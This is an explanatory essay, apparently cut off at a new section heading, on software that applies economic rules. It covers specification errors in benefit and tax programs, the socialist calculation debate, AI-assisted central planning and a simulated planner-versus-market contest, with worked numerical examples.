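# Running economic systems by software, and whether the encoded rules serve human welfare

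## What does it mean for software to govern part of an economy?

In an economy, algorithmic governance is the use of encoded rules to allocate resources, set prices or steer behaviour. An encoded rule is an economic rule that a computer program applies, such as a tax formula, a pricing method or the threshold at which a lender sells a borrower's collateral. Most people encounter several in an ordinary month. Payroll software withholds their income tax, an airline's system reprices seats as a flight fills up, and a bank's scoring program may turn down a loan before an employee sees the application. Electricity markets and blockchain lending systems also use encoded rules.

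Social scientists often draw the boundary elsewhere. In *Algorithmic governance*, Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019) define governance as coordination between actors based on rules. They prefer the word to "regulation" because regulation implies an intended goal, while governance also includes order that nobody planned. This broader definition is useful for economics, because a shopping site's ranking program can determine which small firms survive even if no one at the company intended it to. But they also reserve "algorithmic" for particularly complex computer procedures. This restriction fits the economic case less well, because a three-line benefit formula that a ministry applies to a million households governs much more than a sophisticated model that stays in a laboratory.

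### Three kinds of encoded rule

The simplest kind is the fixed rule, where people write out the whole calculation in advance. For example, a wage supplement might pay a worker 400 euros a month, minus half of whatever she earns above 200 euros. If she earns 500 euros, she loses half of 300 and receives 250. If she earns 1,000, the supplement is zero. Anyone who has the formula can check the payment by hand. Software applies the formula faster and to more people, but it also replaces the clerk who might have noticed an odd case.

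For an optimiser, people write down a goal and some limits, and the program searches for the best arrangement within them. Suppose (the numbers are again illustrative) that a city needs 1,000 litres of milk a day for its schools. Dairy A offers up to 600 litres at 0.80 euros a litre, dairy B up to 500 at 0.90, and dairy C up to 800 at 1.10. The program has to choose the quantities *a*, *b* and *c* that make the total cost

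0.80*a* + 0.90*b* + 1.10*c*

as small as possible, on condition that they add up to 1,000 and that no dairy exceeds its offer. The answer is 600 litres from A, 400 from B and none from C, for 840 euros. The cost expression is the program's objective function, which means the quantity that engineers build an optimising or learning system to make as large or as small as possible. Nobody wrote "buy nothing from dairy C"; that followed from the prices. If the city dislikes depending on one supplier, it can add a limit of half the total for each, and the program then buys 500 litres each from A and B for 850 euros. Whatever the city cares about but leaves out of both the objective function and the limits, such as the treatment of workers at dairy A, has no influence on the result.

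A learned policy is a rule produced by training rather than written by people. A rail company might train a pricing model on several years of bookings. Its engineers choose the data, the form of the model and an objective function, such as revenue per train. A training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters until its prices would, judging by those bookings, bring in as much money as possible. The trained model sets each fare from the route, hour, days to departure and seats left. If the records show that people who book the evening before travel will pay very high fares, the model will charge them more, and a consultant on expenses will see the same high fare as a woman on her way to a sick parent. An inspector can learn very little from reading the parameters, so she has to run cases through the model and look at the fares it returns.

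Working systems often mix these kinds. A supermarket chain can pass a learned demand forecast to an optimiser that plans deliveries, then add a fixed surcharge to the bill.

People supply the data a rule uses, but they also respond to the rule. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, accounts for this by designing rules under which self-interested participants produce a desired result. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics for founding the theory (MAA, 2007). According to VoxEU (2007), Hurwicz began in the 1960s by asking how a planner can reach a good decision when the necessary information is scattered among many people.

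Changing one line of such a rule can change how people bid in a sealed-bid auction. Suppose that a machine is worth 100 euros to a bidder. If the winner pays her own bid, she will bid less than 100, by an amount that depends on what she expects others to bid. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, she does best to bid exactly 100, because her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. If she bids 110, she might beat a rival who bids 105 and pay 105 for something worth 100 to her. If she bids 90, she might lose to a rival who bids 95 and miss a gain of 5. The second rule therefore leads bidders to reveal what the machine is worth to them, at least as long as they know their own valuations and do not collude. If a programmer encodes the first rule when the economist intended the second, the bids will change as well as the prices.

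### From purpose to outcome

An intention passes through five steps before it touches anybody's life. The wage supplement can stand for the rest:

1. **Purpose.** Parliament wants people in low-paid work to have enough to live on.
2. **Written rule.** A statute grants 400 euros a month, less half of monthly earnings above 200 euros.
3. **Specification.** This is the exact statement of what the program must do. Here the statute's "monthly earnings" becomes "all wages that reach the worker's account between the first and the last day of the calendar month".
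4. **Program.** Developers write code to meet the specification, and the agency runs it.
5. **Outcome.** Money arrives or fails to arrive, and people adjust their lives to it.

Suppose a worker's wage of 500 euros is due on the first of each month. One year the first of July is a Sunday, so her employer pays her on Friday, 29 June. The program counts two wages in June and none in July. It pays her nothing for June and 400 euros for July, instead of the usual 250 for each month. Her work and wage haven't changed, but she is 100 euros worse off because her 200-euro allowance went unused in July.

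The fault in this example is in the specification, where somebody took "monthly earnings" to mean wages counted by the date they arrive. The statute is reasonable, and the code has no bugs. If a developer had typed 0.6 instead of 0.5, the fault would have been in the program. If parliament had set the supplement too low to live on, the fault would have been in the written rule, and no programmer could have fixed it. It helps to keep these steps apart because all three faults look much the same to the worker, who gets a payment that is too small.

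Similar schemes exist for AI systems. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) divides the delegation of any task into three steps, each of which can go wrong: a person must identify her goals, convey them to the agent, and rely on the agent to turn them into suitable actions. The paper adds that in practice nobody can separate these steps cleanly. According to Analytics India Magazine, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, distinguish the ideal specification (the wishes behind a system), the design specification (the blueprint from which engineers build it) and the revealed specification (its actual behaviour). In the five steps, "specification" means only the blueprint. The written rule is a separate step because, in public economic life, a statute or a contract usually stands between what people want and what engineers build, and courts can hold an agency to its text.

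### "Code is law" and algorithmic regulation

The worker lost 100 euros because of a definition in a technical document that parliament never voted on. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig saw a general problem of this sort in the early internet. His essay *On liberty in cyberspace*, also titled *Code Is Law* (Harvard Magazine, 2000), describes software and hardware as the regulator of life online. It compares two ways of proving one's age to a website. One certifies only that the visitor is an adult, while the other also discloses the visitor's name, address and citizenship. The visitor's privacy depends on which design the engineers build. Engineers respond to incentives, so the code will not provide privacy if neither customers nor the law demand it. Since people will choose how code regulates either way, Lessig thought the most important question was whether citizens share in that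 choice or leave it to the coders.

His subjects were speech and privacy, but the argument also applies to money. A payment system without a refund function rules out refunds for its users about as thoroughly as a statute could. "Code is law" understates the power of code in one respect, because a program often leaves no way to do what it forbids, while a person who breaks a law can still explain herself to a judge.

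In 2013, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly recommended to governments what Lessig had treated as a danger. His chapter *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, in the book *Beyond Transparency*, named four ingredients of "algorithmic regulation": a deep understanding of the desired outcome, real-time measurement of whether it is happening, algorithms that make adjustments as new data come in, and a periodic, deeper check on the algorithms themselves. His best existing example was the central bank, which watches inflation and adjusts the money supply. He thought legislatures should write goals, rights and limits into law, while the detailed regulations underneath should change as often as a programmer's code does. He imagined road tolls that change with actual traffic. He also praised taxi apps on which passengers' ratings drive out bad drivers, and claimed that this works better than any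 amount of government regulation, but he offered little support beyond users' experience. He did see risks, above all that officials would use data for purposes other than those they were collected for, and he asked for auditable data and for tests against the original goal as well as the rules.

Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On social machines for algorithmic regulation*, point out that clear outcomes, constant measurement and automatic adjustment are also what an engineer requires of a feedback-control system. A thermostat is one such system, and it shows where O'Reilly's proposal is weakest. It holds a room at 20 degrees very well but cannot help a family that disagrees about the temperature. The writer Evgeny Morozov made a political version of this objection in an essay excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Evgeny Morozov on the dangers of Algorithmic Regulation*. He argued that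 O'Reilly expects better data to resolve conflict, when much of it comes from opposed interests and ideologies. This seems right for many economic rules. Drivers and residents can read the same traffic figures and still want different tolls. The objection is weaker where people agree on the aim and disagree only about the means. O'Reilly's insistence on a clear outcome could be read as limiting his method to such cases, though he is enthusiastic about using it far more widely.

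The legal scholar Karen Yeung then turned the slogan into a concept that researchers could use without endorsing it. In *Algorithmic regulation*, Yeung (2018) defines the concept as decision-making that manages risk or alters behaviour by continually computing knowledge from data about the regulated environment, in order to reach a preset goal. She sorts such systems into eight forms by three choices: whether the standard of behaviour is fixed or adaptive, whether monitoring uses historic data or predictions, and whether the system executes a sanction automatically or only recommends one to a human. For example, a toll that follows a forecast of congestion and bills drivers automatically combines an adaptive standard, prediction and automatic execution. A program that checks past records against a fixed speed limit and suggests to an officer whom to fine takes the opposite option on all three.

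The wage supplement hardly counts as algorithmic regulation under Yeung's definition, since it gathers no data about its own effects and never adjusts. It is still an encoded rule, and its lack of feedback is part of the problem, because nothing in the system would alert anyone to the June payment.

### Aligned with whom?

The value alignment of a rule is the degree to which its effects match the values that people want it to serve. This definition does not specify which people. Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment for AI systems, and the distinction also works for any encoded rule. Direct alignment means that a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or body that creates and controls it. Social alignment means that it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. Social alignment therefore includes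 what economists call externalities, which are effects on other people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated for them.

Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, who develops a recommendation model to maximise the time and attention that users give to a social network. The model succeeds, but it also sharply increases political polarisation, and when Mark finds out he changes nothing. The system is directly aligned because it does what its operator wanted, but it is not socially aligned because it harms everybody else. (The polarisation is a premise of the example; whether a real network has that effect is an empirical question.) In another version elsewhere in the paper, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. Korinek and Balwit count this as a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the model too narrow a goal and got something he did not want. The model and its effects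 are the same in both versions, so one has to know what the operator wanted, as well as the code, to tell whether a rule is directly aligned.

A rule can be socially aligned and still harm some people, as long as society would choose the resulting balance of gains and losses. For example, a firm whose pricing program wins customers from a rival imposes a loss on the rival, but most societies permit this because they think competition benefits consumers. How to measure the balance of gains and losses is a separate and difficult subject.

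Direct and social alignment should coincide for a public rule. Korinek and Balwit observe that social alignment would reduce to direct alignment if society itself built and controlled the system. A benefits agency is perhaps the closest real case, but even an agency has a budget to keep and may be content with a program that pays out less than parliament intended. Society also has no complete ranking of outcomes that an agency could copy into a specification, so Korinek and Balwit ask only that a system respect the rankings on which people broadly agree. Nearly everyone would agree that a low-paid worker should not lose 100 euros by working on a Sunday, so a program that takes the money from her is socially misaligned. People disagree about whether the supplement should shrink by a half or by a third of her extra earnings, and until they settle that by some other means, there is no social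 preference for the program to follow or violate.

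## Could a computer plan a whole economy?

The most ambitious form of algorithmic governance would be a program that decides what an entire country produces. Economists were arguing about central planning before computers existed, in what is now called the socialist calculation debate. The debate mostly leaves aside disagreements about values. Its main question is whether planners who knew exactly what people wanted to consume could work out how to produce it without wasting labour and materials.

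### Prices without owners

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), thought planners could not run a whole economy rationally. He imagined a state that owns every factory, mine and machine and gives each citizen coupons for consumer goods. People would still trade these goods with one another, so consumer goods would still have money prices. If one cigar exchanged for five cigarettes, the state would have to respect that rate when it handed out tobacco. But the state would own every lathe and every tonne of copper, so nobody would buy or sell them. These production goods would therefore have no prices, and planners could not add up the cost of anything.

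Suppose the planners can wire a town with either copper or aluminium cable. Engineers can list the metal, electricity and hours of work that each option needs, but these are measured in different units, and each option needs more of some inputs and less of others. A private firm multiplies each quantity by its price and picks the option with the lower total. The price of copper reflects what other firms would pay for it, so the firm accounts for the metal's other uses without knowing what they are. Mises's planners have no such prices. He allowed that an economy in which nothing ever changed could manage without them, since it could repeat last year's methods.

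The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that planners could find prices by trial and error. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of the essay by Mises, consumers in Lange's scheme shop in an ordinary market. The managers of state enterprises must minimise their costs and expand output until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for. A Central Planning Board sets a price for every input, then raises it if demand exceeds supply and lowers it if supply exceeds demand. In an invented example, the board prices copper at 5,000 euros a tonne, and factories order 900 tonnes while mines offer 700. At 6,000 euros the figures are 820 and 780, and at 6,250 both are 800. The board has found a usable price for copper even though the mines have no private owner, and without needing to know what the factories wanted the copper for.

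Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, doubted that the managers would follow their instructions. According to Kochanowicz, he asked what would motivate them and what would stop them from cheating, and he expected the state to need an army of inspectors to check their calculations. This objection concerns incentives, so a better method of finding prices would not answer it.

Lange returned to the subject almost thirty years later in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). He recalled that Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had written the conditions for a balanced socialist economy as a system of simultaneous equations. Hayek and Lionel Robbins had objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice, and Lange's planning board had been his way around this difficulty. Now he would answer them "so what's the trouble?", because a computer would solve the equations in less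 than a second. He described the market as an old and slow computing device whose trial prices overshoot and may never settle. Every price change in a market also makes some people richer and others poorer, while a trial price inside a computer affects nobody.

He still saw a place for markets, because some economic processes might be too complex for any computer and socialist countries already distributed consumer goods through shops. Planners would therefore have to check the computer's forecasts against the market. For long-term investment he preferred mathematical programming, in which planners choose an objective function, such as the growth of national income, and the computer calculates shadow prices. A shadow price is the amount by which one more unit of a scarce resource would improve the objective. In the school-milk example, dairy A ran out at 600 litres. One more litre from A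 at 0.80 euros would have replaced a litre from B at 0.90, so the shadow price of A's capacity was 0.10 euros. The optimiser calculated this value even though no one traded the capacity. This seems to me to answer the narrow version of Mises's argument, but the value is right only if the planners know what each dairy can supply and at what cost.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that the facts needed to plan an economy never come together in one mind. They are scattered among people who know their own machines, suppliers and customers, and many go out of date within days. Acemoglu's column *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (2023) retells Hayek's example of tin. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and everyone who uses it economises without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. On this view, a planner's main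 difficulty is finding out what to put in the equations rather than solving them.

### A plan for two goods

A small plan makes the difference between calculation and knowledge easier to see. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis, which records how much of each product the production of every other product uses up. Its basic equation is

x = Ax + d,

where *x* lists the total output of each good, *d* lists what is left for consumers, and the table *A* gives the inputs needed per unit of output. Total output has to cover both the goods that industry uses up and the goods that households receive.

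Imagine an economy that makes only grain and fuel, and distils the fuel from grain. All the numbers are illustrative. A unit of grain takes 0.2 units of grain as seed and 0.4 units of fuel for the tractors. A unit of fuel takes 0.3 units of grain and 0.1 units of fuel. Households want 60 units of grain and 30 of fuel. The plan must therefore satisfy two equations:

grain = 0.2 × grain + 0.3 × fuel + 60

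fuel = 0.4 × grain + 0.1 × fuel + 30

The solution is 105 units of grain and 80 of fuel. Farms keep 21 units of grain as seed and the distilleries take 24, which leaves the 60 that households want. Farms use 42 units of fuel and the distilleries use 8, which leaves 30.

A computer can also reach this answer in rounds. It starts with the 60 units of grain and 30 of fuel that households want, and works out that producing them takes 21 more units of grain and 27 of fuel. Producing those takes another 12.3 and 11.1. The additions roughly halve each time, and the totals approach 105 and 80. This works as long as the additions shrink; if they grew, the economy would use up more in production than it made.

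Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell used this kind of arithmetic to revive the case for planning in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) summarises their proposal as planning in physical units, balancing supplies by repeated calculation and keeping accounts in labour time. Labour time would serve as the common unit that Mises said planners would lack. Suppose that a unit of grain takes 1 hour of direct work and a unit of fuel takes 3. Adding the work that went into their inputs, and into the inputs of those inputs, brings the totals to 3.5 hours for grain and 4.5 for fuel. Planners can use such totals to compare two ways of making the same thing. Mises had objected that labour accounting treats unlike kinds of work as alike and ignores the scarcity of natural resources. For example, an hour spent pumping from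 a nearly empty well counts the same as an hour at a full one.

With Greg Michaelson, Cockshott and Cottrell also argued that a market has no advantage in principle as a calculator. If finding a balanced set of prices is too hard for a central computer, it is also too hard for millions of traders, because a universal computer can compute whatever another computer can. I find this a convincing reply to the claim that markets solve a problem no machine could, but it leaves open where the machine would get its data.

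Computers can now do the arithmetic of planning much faster. In a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev repeats his colleague Nikolai Fedorenko's joke that computers would need 30,000 years to produce a fully balanced plan for the next year. Fernández Salguero reports a test in which a program ran ninety rounds of the input-output calculation for 2,600 sectors in 0.0081 seconds. A real plan would have to distinguish many more products and choose among production methods, so the test covers only the easiest part. Fernández Salguero still concludes that the size of the equations is now a poor reason to reject planning.

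In the earlier plan for grain and fuel, a wet harvest might raise the grain needed for each unit of fuel from 0.3 units to 0.4. If the ministry's table still shows 0.3, it will order 105 units of grain and 80 of fuel as before. Farms will keep 21 units of grain for seed and distilleries will use 32 instead of 24, leaving only 52 for households that want 60. With the right figure, the computer would have ordered about 118 units of grain and 86 of fuel. It would have found that plan just as fast, so the shortage comes from the outdated figure and not from the difficulty of the calculation.

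A foreman at one of the distilleries probably noticed the damp grain in the first week. The ministry will learn of it only if he realises that it matters, finds somewhere to report it and has no reason to lie. A manager who wants an easier target might report 0.4 even in a dry year. With a market, or with Lange's original board, the distilleries would have ordered more grain and its price would have risen. A mistake in the board's assumptions about production would have shown up as a shortage, a safeguard that a one-off calculation lacks. But the board would have found the shortage only after it began, and dishonest orders would have misled it too.

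### Two unfinished networks

The Soviet Union and Chile both had plans to speed up the flow of information to their planners. In 1962, the Soviet computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide network for managing the economy. Even *AI won't fix central planning*, a Cosmos Institute essay that opposes planning, attributes the project's end to the authorities' refusal to pay for it, although Glushkov argued that it would earn back its cost several times over. Since the state never built the network, the project is little evidence of whether it would have worked.

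Chile got further with Project Cybersyn, which Salvador Allende's socialist government developed from 1971. It used telex machines to send production data from industry to the centre. Fernández Salguero, drawing on a history by Eden Medina, describes statistical checks that flagged unusual results, while people made the decisions and passed only selected problems upward. This feedback system was closer to O'Reilly's "algorithmic regulation" than to Lange's equations, and it was not meant to calculate an optimal plan for the nation. Political, organisational and material limits hampered it, and the military coup of 1973 ended it. Cybersyn never ran an economy, so I don't think it supports the claim that planning works or the claim that it fails, though people sometimes cite it as proof of one or the other.

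### AI and the person on the spot

Lange's computer could process only what somebody had already written down. Modern AI systems learn from speech, images and sales records, which might let a central office collect some of the knowledge that Hayek thought had to stay local. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model this possibility mathematically in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. Their model concerns ownership within and between firms, and its main example is a chain of cafés with a headquarters and two local managers.

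The parties first decide who owns the cafés. Each then makes investments that no contract can fully specify, such as the effort a manager puts into learning her neighbourhood's tastes. Finally they divide the proceeds, and each party's share depends on what it could produce alone or with some of the others. A manager who owns her café can threaten to leave and run it herself, which she couldn't do if headquarters owned it. She therefore gets more of the benefit from her effort and tries harder.

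Two symbols describe the trade-off:

- **λ (lambda)**, the coordination multiplier, is at least 1. It measures how many times more an extra bit of investment yields when headquarters directs both cafés together than when only one is available.
- **α (alpha)**, local autonomy, lies between 0 and 1. It is the fraction of her extra product with headquarters that a manager could still achieve alone with her own café.

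Let *v* be the extra product of a little more effort by a manager who works with headquarters and one café. The rule for dividing the proceeds averages over every order in which the three parties could join. The manager joins before headquarters in half of the orders, and then she contributes only what she can do alone. In one-sixth of them she joins headquarters while the other manager is absent. The remaining third gives her the same incentive under either kind of ownership. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if

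λ*v*/6 > *v*/6 + α*v*/2,

which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so the condition is sufficient for central ownership to produce more in total. If α is 0.2, a λ above 1.6 is enough. If α is 0.5, the threshold rises to 2.5. The condition isn't necessary, because central ownership can still win below the threshold when investment by headquarters is especially valuable.

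All this assumes that headquarters can use what it owns. In the version that represents Hayek's argument, a café is useless without its manager's local knowledge, which she cannot transfer. When headquarters bargains with one manager, owning the other café adds nothing, because the person who knows how to run it is absent. Coordination is then no reason for central ownership. Local ownership still makes the managers try harder, so it always produces more. If AI can turn the knowledge into data, headquarters can own it along with the ovens, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

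Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add a limit on attention. Suppose there are *N* similar cafés and headquarters can process information about only *K* of them. The sufficient condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, the threshold is about 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 cafés and about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. So more processing power favours central control even if nobody's knowledge changes.

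The model is a useful statement of Hayek's point because it shows which assumption AI would have to overturn. It is much less informative about a planned economy, because a chain that centralises every decision still buys its flour at a market price. The model doesn't explain how planners would value flour if nobody sold it.

Much of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to direct when each shop mixed dough, what it baked and when it gave away samples. Walmart linked its stores to its head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retailing has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and other studies they cite find that firms which invest heavily in information technology grow larger. These facts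 fit the theory, but growth in large firms doesn't show that decisions are centralized, because a large chain can leave many of them to its branches. The Mrs. Fields and Walmart systems are better evidence on who decides, though both are decades older than the AI in question. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. They also mention Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let a language model run a small shop. The model failed to make a profit and made some comically bad choices.

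Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss several forces that work against centralisation. Some knowledge may be hard to codify, particularly knowledge about rare situations for which there are few data. Signals take time to travel, so a machine on the spot can react faster than a distant one, and even an economy run entirely by AI might spread decisions among many systems. Competition and privacy law can prevent centralisation, and people may want a human judge or doctor. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy if AI keeps improving.

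### Could AI push the other way?

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the economist Avi Goldfarb questions where the hidden knowledge is. A franchise's local routines are often already in a manual, while the skill in marketing and supply chains is at headquarters. If AI makes that skill easy to copy, a restaurant owner can forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also expects AI to let individuals do work that once took whole departments, and thinks it may spread as quickly as earlier computing technologies did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also flow outwards from the centre, but they think central control would still prevail where branches depend heavily on one another.

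Both sides cite the prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that one person will someday run a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think this would be extreme concentration, while Goldfarb thinks it could be radical decentralisation. They seem to disagree because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig look at how much a single owner controls, and Goldfarb looks at how many people can become owners. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and command economies from a model of firms, but leaves others to judge that step. I share that doubt, and the market price of flour illustrates why.

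The Cosmos Institute's reply is more fundamental and includes three distinct arguments. The first concerns tacit knowledge, meaning what people know but can't put into words. When a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan, a bank manager senses that something is wrong from his posture, his speech and their past meetings taken together, whereas a dataset would contain only what somebody had chosen to record. The Institute admits that people once used driving as an example of such knowledge and that cars now drive themselves, but it believes that social judgement is different in kind. It may be right, but this is still a claim about what machines will be unable to learn, and the example of driving is a reason for caution. A planning system also doesn't need to understand the business owner as the bank manager does if it predicts his repayments as well as she does.

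Discovery is a harder problem for the planner. Nobody knows whether a new product will sell until somebody offers it, so an entrepreneur who tries one creates new knowledge. Akio Morita launched Sony's Walkman in 1979 even though his colleagues objected and the company's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. A planning computer with perfect access to those surveys would presumably have cancelled it. A planned economy could run its own experiments, but it would have to give up some central control by letting people or programs spend resources on ideas that do poorly in the central forecast.

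The Walkman also illustrates the third argument, that economic life changes what people want. Many customers discovered that they wanted music on the move only after they could buy it. Lange made the same point in his 1967 essay, where he wrote that the television industry creates the demand for television sets. He concluded that planners should take long-term investment out of the market, because current prices are a bad guide to it. The Cosmos Institute concludes that there is no fixed economy for planners to model. Each side has found a weakness in the other's method, since neither current prices nor current data show what people will want in the future. An advantage of the market is that several firms can bet on different futures, and those that guess wrong lose mainly their own investors' money.

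Acemoglu agrees with Hayek about discovery, but his main objection is political. Even if AI could do all the calculations, he would fear concentrating power in whoever controlled it. His example is the famine of the early 1930s, which he says killed five million Ukrainians. In his account, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible from the region. Better computers would not have saved anybody and might have made the seizures more thorough. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, such a plan is directly aligned with its operator and catastrophically misaligned with society. Acemoglu doesn't think private ownership removes the danger, because a few large companies may come to control most people's information. He therefore favours regulation to keep the economy decentralised, although Hayek is usually cited in arguments against regulation.

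### A simulated contest

A computer simulation can at least compare a planner with a market under stated conditions. In a single-author preprint from June 2026, Fernández Salguero examined a program that does this. The program generates artificial economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner receives estimates of consumer demand with an average error of about 3%, solves Leontief's equation and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, firms adjust output and prices over ten rounds. A separate part of the program then calculates a loss for each system, where lower is better, from eleven measures, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution, using many different sets of weights.

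Over the first ten invented economies, the planner's average loss was 0.1018, compared with 0.3072 for the market and 0.2679 for a variant of the market with more protection against shortages. The planner also won in every further economy and under every set of weights. Fernández Salguero then searched for conditions, such as bad data or damaged transport, under which the improved market would beat the planner, and found none, though the search was short.

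He doesn't conclude that planning is better, and he spends most of the paper explaining why. In a representative economy, 61 of the 150 sectors, or 40.7%, had no firm at all. The program assigns each firm to a sector at random and no firm can move into an empty one, so gaps of this size are normal. Small amounts of informal supply and reserves fill part of them. The planner, by contrast, sets a target for every sector. In a real market, the chance to make money would draw firms into an empty sector, but the simulation leaves this out.

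The two systems also operate under different physical constraints. The planner uses the table of inputs to set production, but firms in the market never have to buy those inputs. This could make production too easy for the firms, but it also prevents them from responding to bottlenecks as the planner can. The planner has direct access to the production table and every sector's capacity, and it receives a correction based on local information that Hayek would have expected it to lack. It raises essential supplies towards 94% of demand wherever capacity allows, which is close to what the scoring rewards, and the market has no similar emergency rule. The program also sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. No plan can lose points for forced labour or unfair rationing, so the simulation cannot reproduce the danger that worries Acemoglu.

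The program also scores shortages incorrectly. It compares the planner's total output with what consumers want, although industry uses part of that output. For the grain and fuel plan, it would compare 105 units of grain with the 60 that households want and record no shortage, even in the wet year, when households received 52.

Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer contest in which both systems face the same production network, pay for their information and can start new lines of production. He would also use data from a real country and let an independent team design some of the tests. He expects the planner to win less often.

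## How does a written economic rule become a program?

Governments already use programs to apply tax and benefit law to millions of households. Such a program needs far less information than a planning computer, because parliament has settled the aim and each household supplies its own facts. But whoever turns the statute into complete, unambiguous instructions ends up deciding many questions that parliament didn't.

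Take a child benefit with three clauses (the amounts are illustrative):

1. A household with a child receives 200 euros a month.
2. A household with a monthly income above 1,500 euros receives nothing.
3. A household with a disabled child keeps the payment up to an income of 2,500 euros.

### From clauses to code

The programmer first looks for the inputs, the facts the program needs about each household. Here they seem to be the household's income, whether it has a child and whether a child is disabled. She then has to define them. For example, she needs to know whether a grandmother's pension counts towards the 1,500 euros if she lives with the family, and whether income means what the parents earn before tax or what reaches their account. Another law may answer some of these questions, and whoever writes the specification has to answer the rest.

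The clauses also need an order. Read literally, the second and third contradict each other for a family with a disabled child and an income of 1,800 euros. A human reader hardly notices, because she takes the third clause as an exception to the second. A programmer who follows the order of the statute might instead write a chain of tests that stops at the first one that fits:

```
if income > 1500: pay 0
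otherwise, if there is a disabled child and income <= 2500: pay 200
otherwise: pay 200
```

The family with 1,800 euros meets the first test and gets nothing, because the program never reaches the line about disabled children. A program that treats the last clause as an exception pays the family 200 euros.

| Monthly income | Disabled child | Program stops at first match | Last clause is an exception |
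|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | no | 200 | 200 |
| 1,800 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 1,800 | yes | 0 | 200 |
| 2,600 | yes | 0 | 0 |

The two programs disagree about only one of these four households, so a tester who tried only the other three would find nothing wrong. Swapping the first two tests repairs the program. That is easy with three clauses on one page, but *CUTECat* (2024), which presents a testing tool for legal programs, notes that exceptions in real statutes are often scattered across several articles.

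Rounding can also decide a case. If a mother earns 1,500.30 euros and the program rounds to whole euros before checking whether her income is above 1,500, she gets the benefit. If it checks before rounding, she loses 200 euros because of the extra 30 cents. Dates can also change the result, as they did in the example of the worker with two wages in June and for real claimants of Britain's Universal Credit.

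*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) discusses a date problem in Section 121 of the American tax code. People who sell their main home can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their taxable income if they owned the home and lived in it for two of the previous five years. A regulation sets a year at 365 days for this rule, so two years are 730 days. A seller whose two years include a 29 February can therefore move out a day early and still qualify. Without the regulation, a programmer would have had to choose between counting days and counting calendar years, and that choice could have determined whether a seller owed tax on up to $250,000.

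Finally, lawyers work out the correct results for some sample cases and compare them with the program's. This helps only where the lawyers agree on the correct result. For the grandmother's pension, someone has to give a ruling before anyone can write the test.

### Words with an unsettled edge

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why no drafter can settle all of this in advance. In a 1958 debate with the American Lon Fuller, he imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or roller skates. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of a word's meaning its "open texture". Fuller thought that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. His example was a working army truck that people want to set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but the rule hardly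 seems meant to keep it out.

A park keeper can wait until someone turns up on roller skates to decide whether the rule covers them, but a programmer has to decide beforehand, and her decision applies to every skater in every park that uses the program. In that sense she makes law, even if she thinks she is only filling in a technical detail. Only some of the choices in the child benefit example are cases of open texture. "Income" has an unsettled edge, since a gift from an uncle might or might not count, whereas the statute has no rule on rounding, and the order of the clauses is a matter of structure. All three choices affect the family's payment.

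Programmers can keep open texture out of the code by making the judgement it requires an input. The program that Merigoux and colleagues wrote for Section 121 takes as input the periods in which the seller used the house as her principal residence. It does not decide whether a flat where she slept four nights a week qualifies. A person still makes that judgement, though perhaps only by entering two dates on a form that has no room for an explanation.

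Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Nay argues in *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* that legislators write so many standards because they cannot predict every circumstance in which their laws will apply. Nay runs a company that sells AI for legal compliance, but lawyers have long made the same point. The distinction suggests that a speed limit, at least, should be easy to program.

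### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

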